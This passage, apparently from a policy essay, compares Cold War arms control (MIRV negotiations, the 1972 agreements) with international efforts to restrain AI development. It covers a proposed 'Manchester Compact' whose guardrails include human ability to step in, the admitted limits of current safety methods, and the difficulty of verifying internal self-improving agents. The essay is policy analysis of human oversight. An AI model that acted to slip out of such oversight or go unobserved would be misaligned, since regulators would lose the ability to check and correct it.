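Negotiators in the same talks failed to stop MIRVs. In 1970 the United States offered to ban testing and deployment but insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but allow tests. Each offer suited the country that made it, because the Americans had already tested MIRVs. A ban on testing would have kept the Soviet Union behind, and continued testing would have let it catch up.

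A 1981 study by Makins, quoted by Leitenberg, suggests that timing also mattered. Countries have the best chance of banning a weapon when its design is clear enough to judge but neither side is ready to deploy it. That period lasted for years with missile defense, because the technology stalled, but was extremely brief with MIRV. Once both sides have mastered a weapon, they are more likely to agree on generous numerical limits than on a ban.

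The 1972 agreements clearly did not end the competition in offensive weapons. Within a week of the signing, Pentagon officials presented Congress with a list of new or accelerated weapons programs, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Defense Secretary Laird and the head of the Joint Chiefs said they could not support the agreements without such programs. Laird's own list included better reentry vehicles, the part of a missile that carries a warhead to its target. The Pentagon would probably have asked for some of these programs anyway.

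AI companies can't easily make such an agreement among themselves, even though some of their leaders support a slowdown. An antitrust suit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google of illegally coordinating to slow development, at the expense of paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). If rivalry drives autonomy, governments may need to organize the restraint, or at least make it lawful.

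On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
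- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of possible standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international deal before it introduces a dedicated AI law. British users will therefore have little new protection if the talks fail. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China.

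The guardrail about stepping in may be hard to satisfy even if every country signs. The institute itself said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Timing is also a problem because, at METR's latest rate, the length of task that agents can handle would grow tenfold during a year of talks. By Makins's reasoning, a ban on agents that work unattended probably comes too late, since several companies already sell them. Limits on fully automated AI research have a better chance, because OpenAI doesn't expect to have a system that can do it until 2028.

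A treaty meant to curb rivalry would still bind developers if investors turned out to be the reason products were becoming more autonomous. It would do less to restrain users who switch off approvals on their own computers, unless countries also agreed on which permissions a product may offer.

Checking compliance would be harder than it was with missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. They argue that AI has no comparable test for harmful behavior. Default settings are easier to check, since an inspector can buy a subscription and see whether the agent asks before it acts. But the inspector couldn't tell from a subscription how many agents the company runs on its own research, where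 the self-improvement that Burnham fears would begin.
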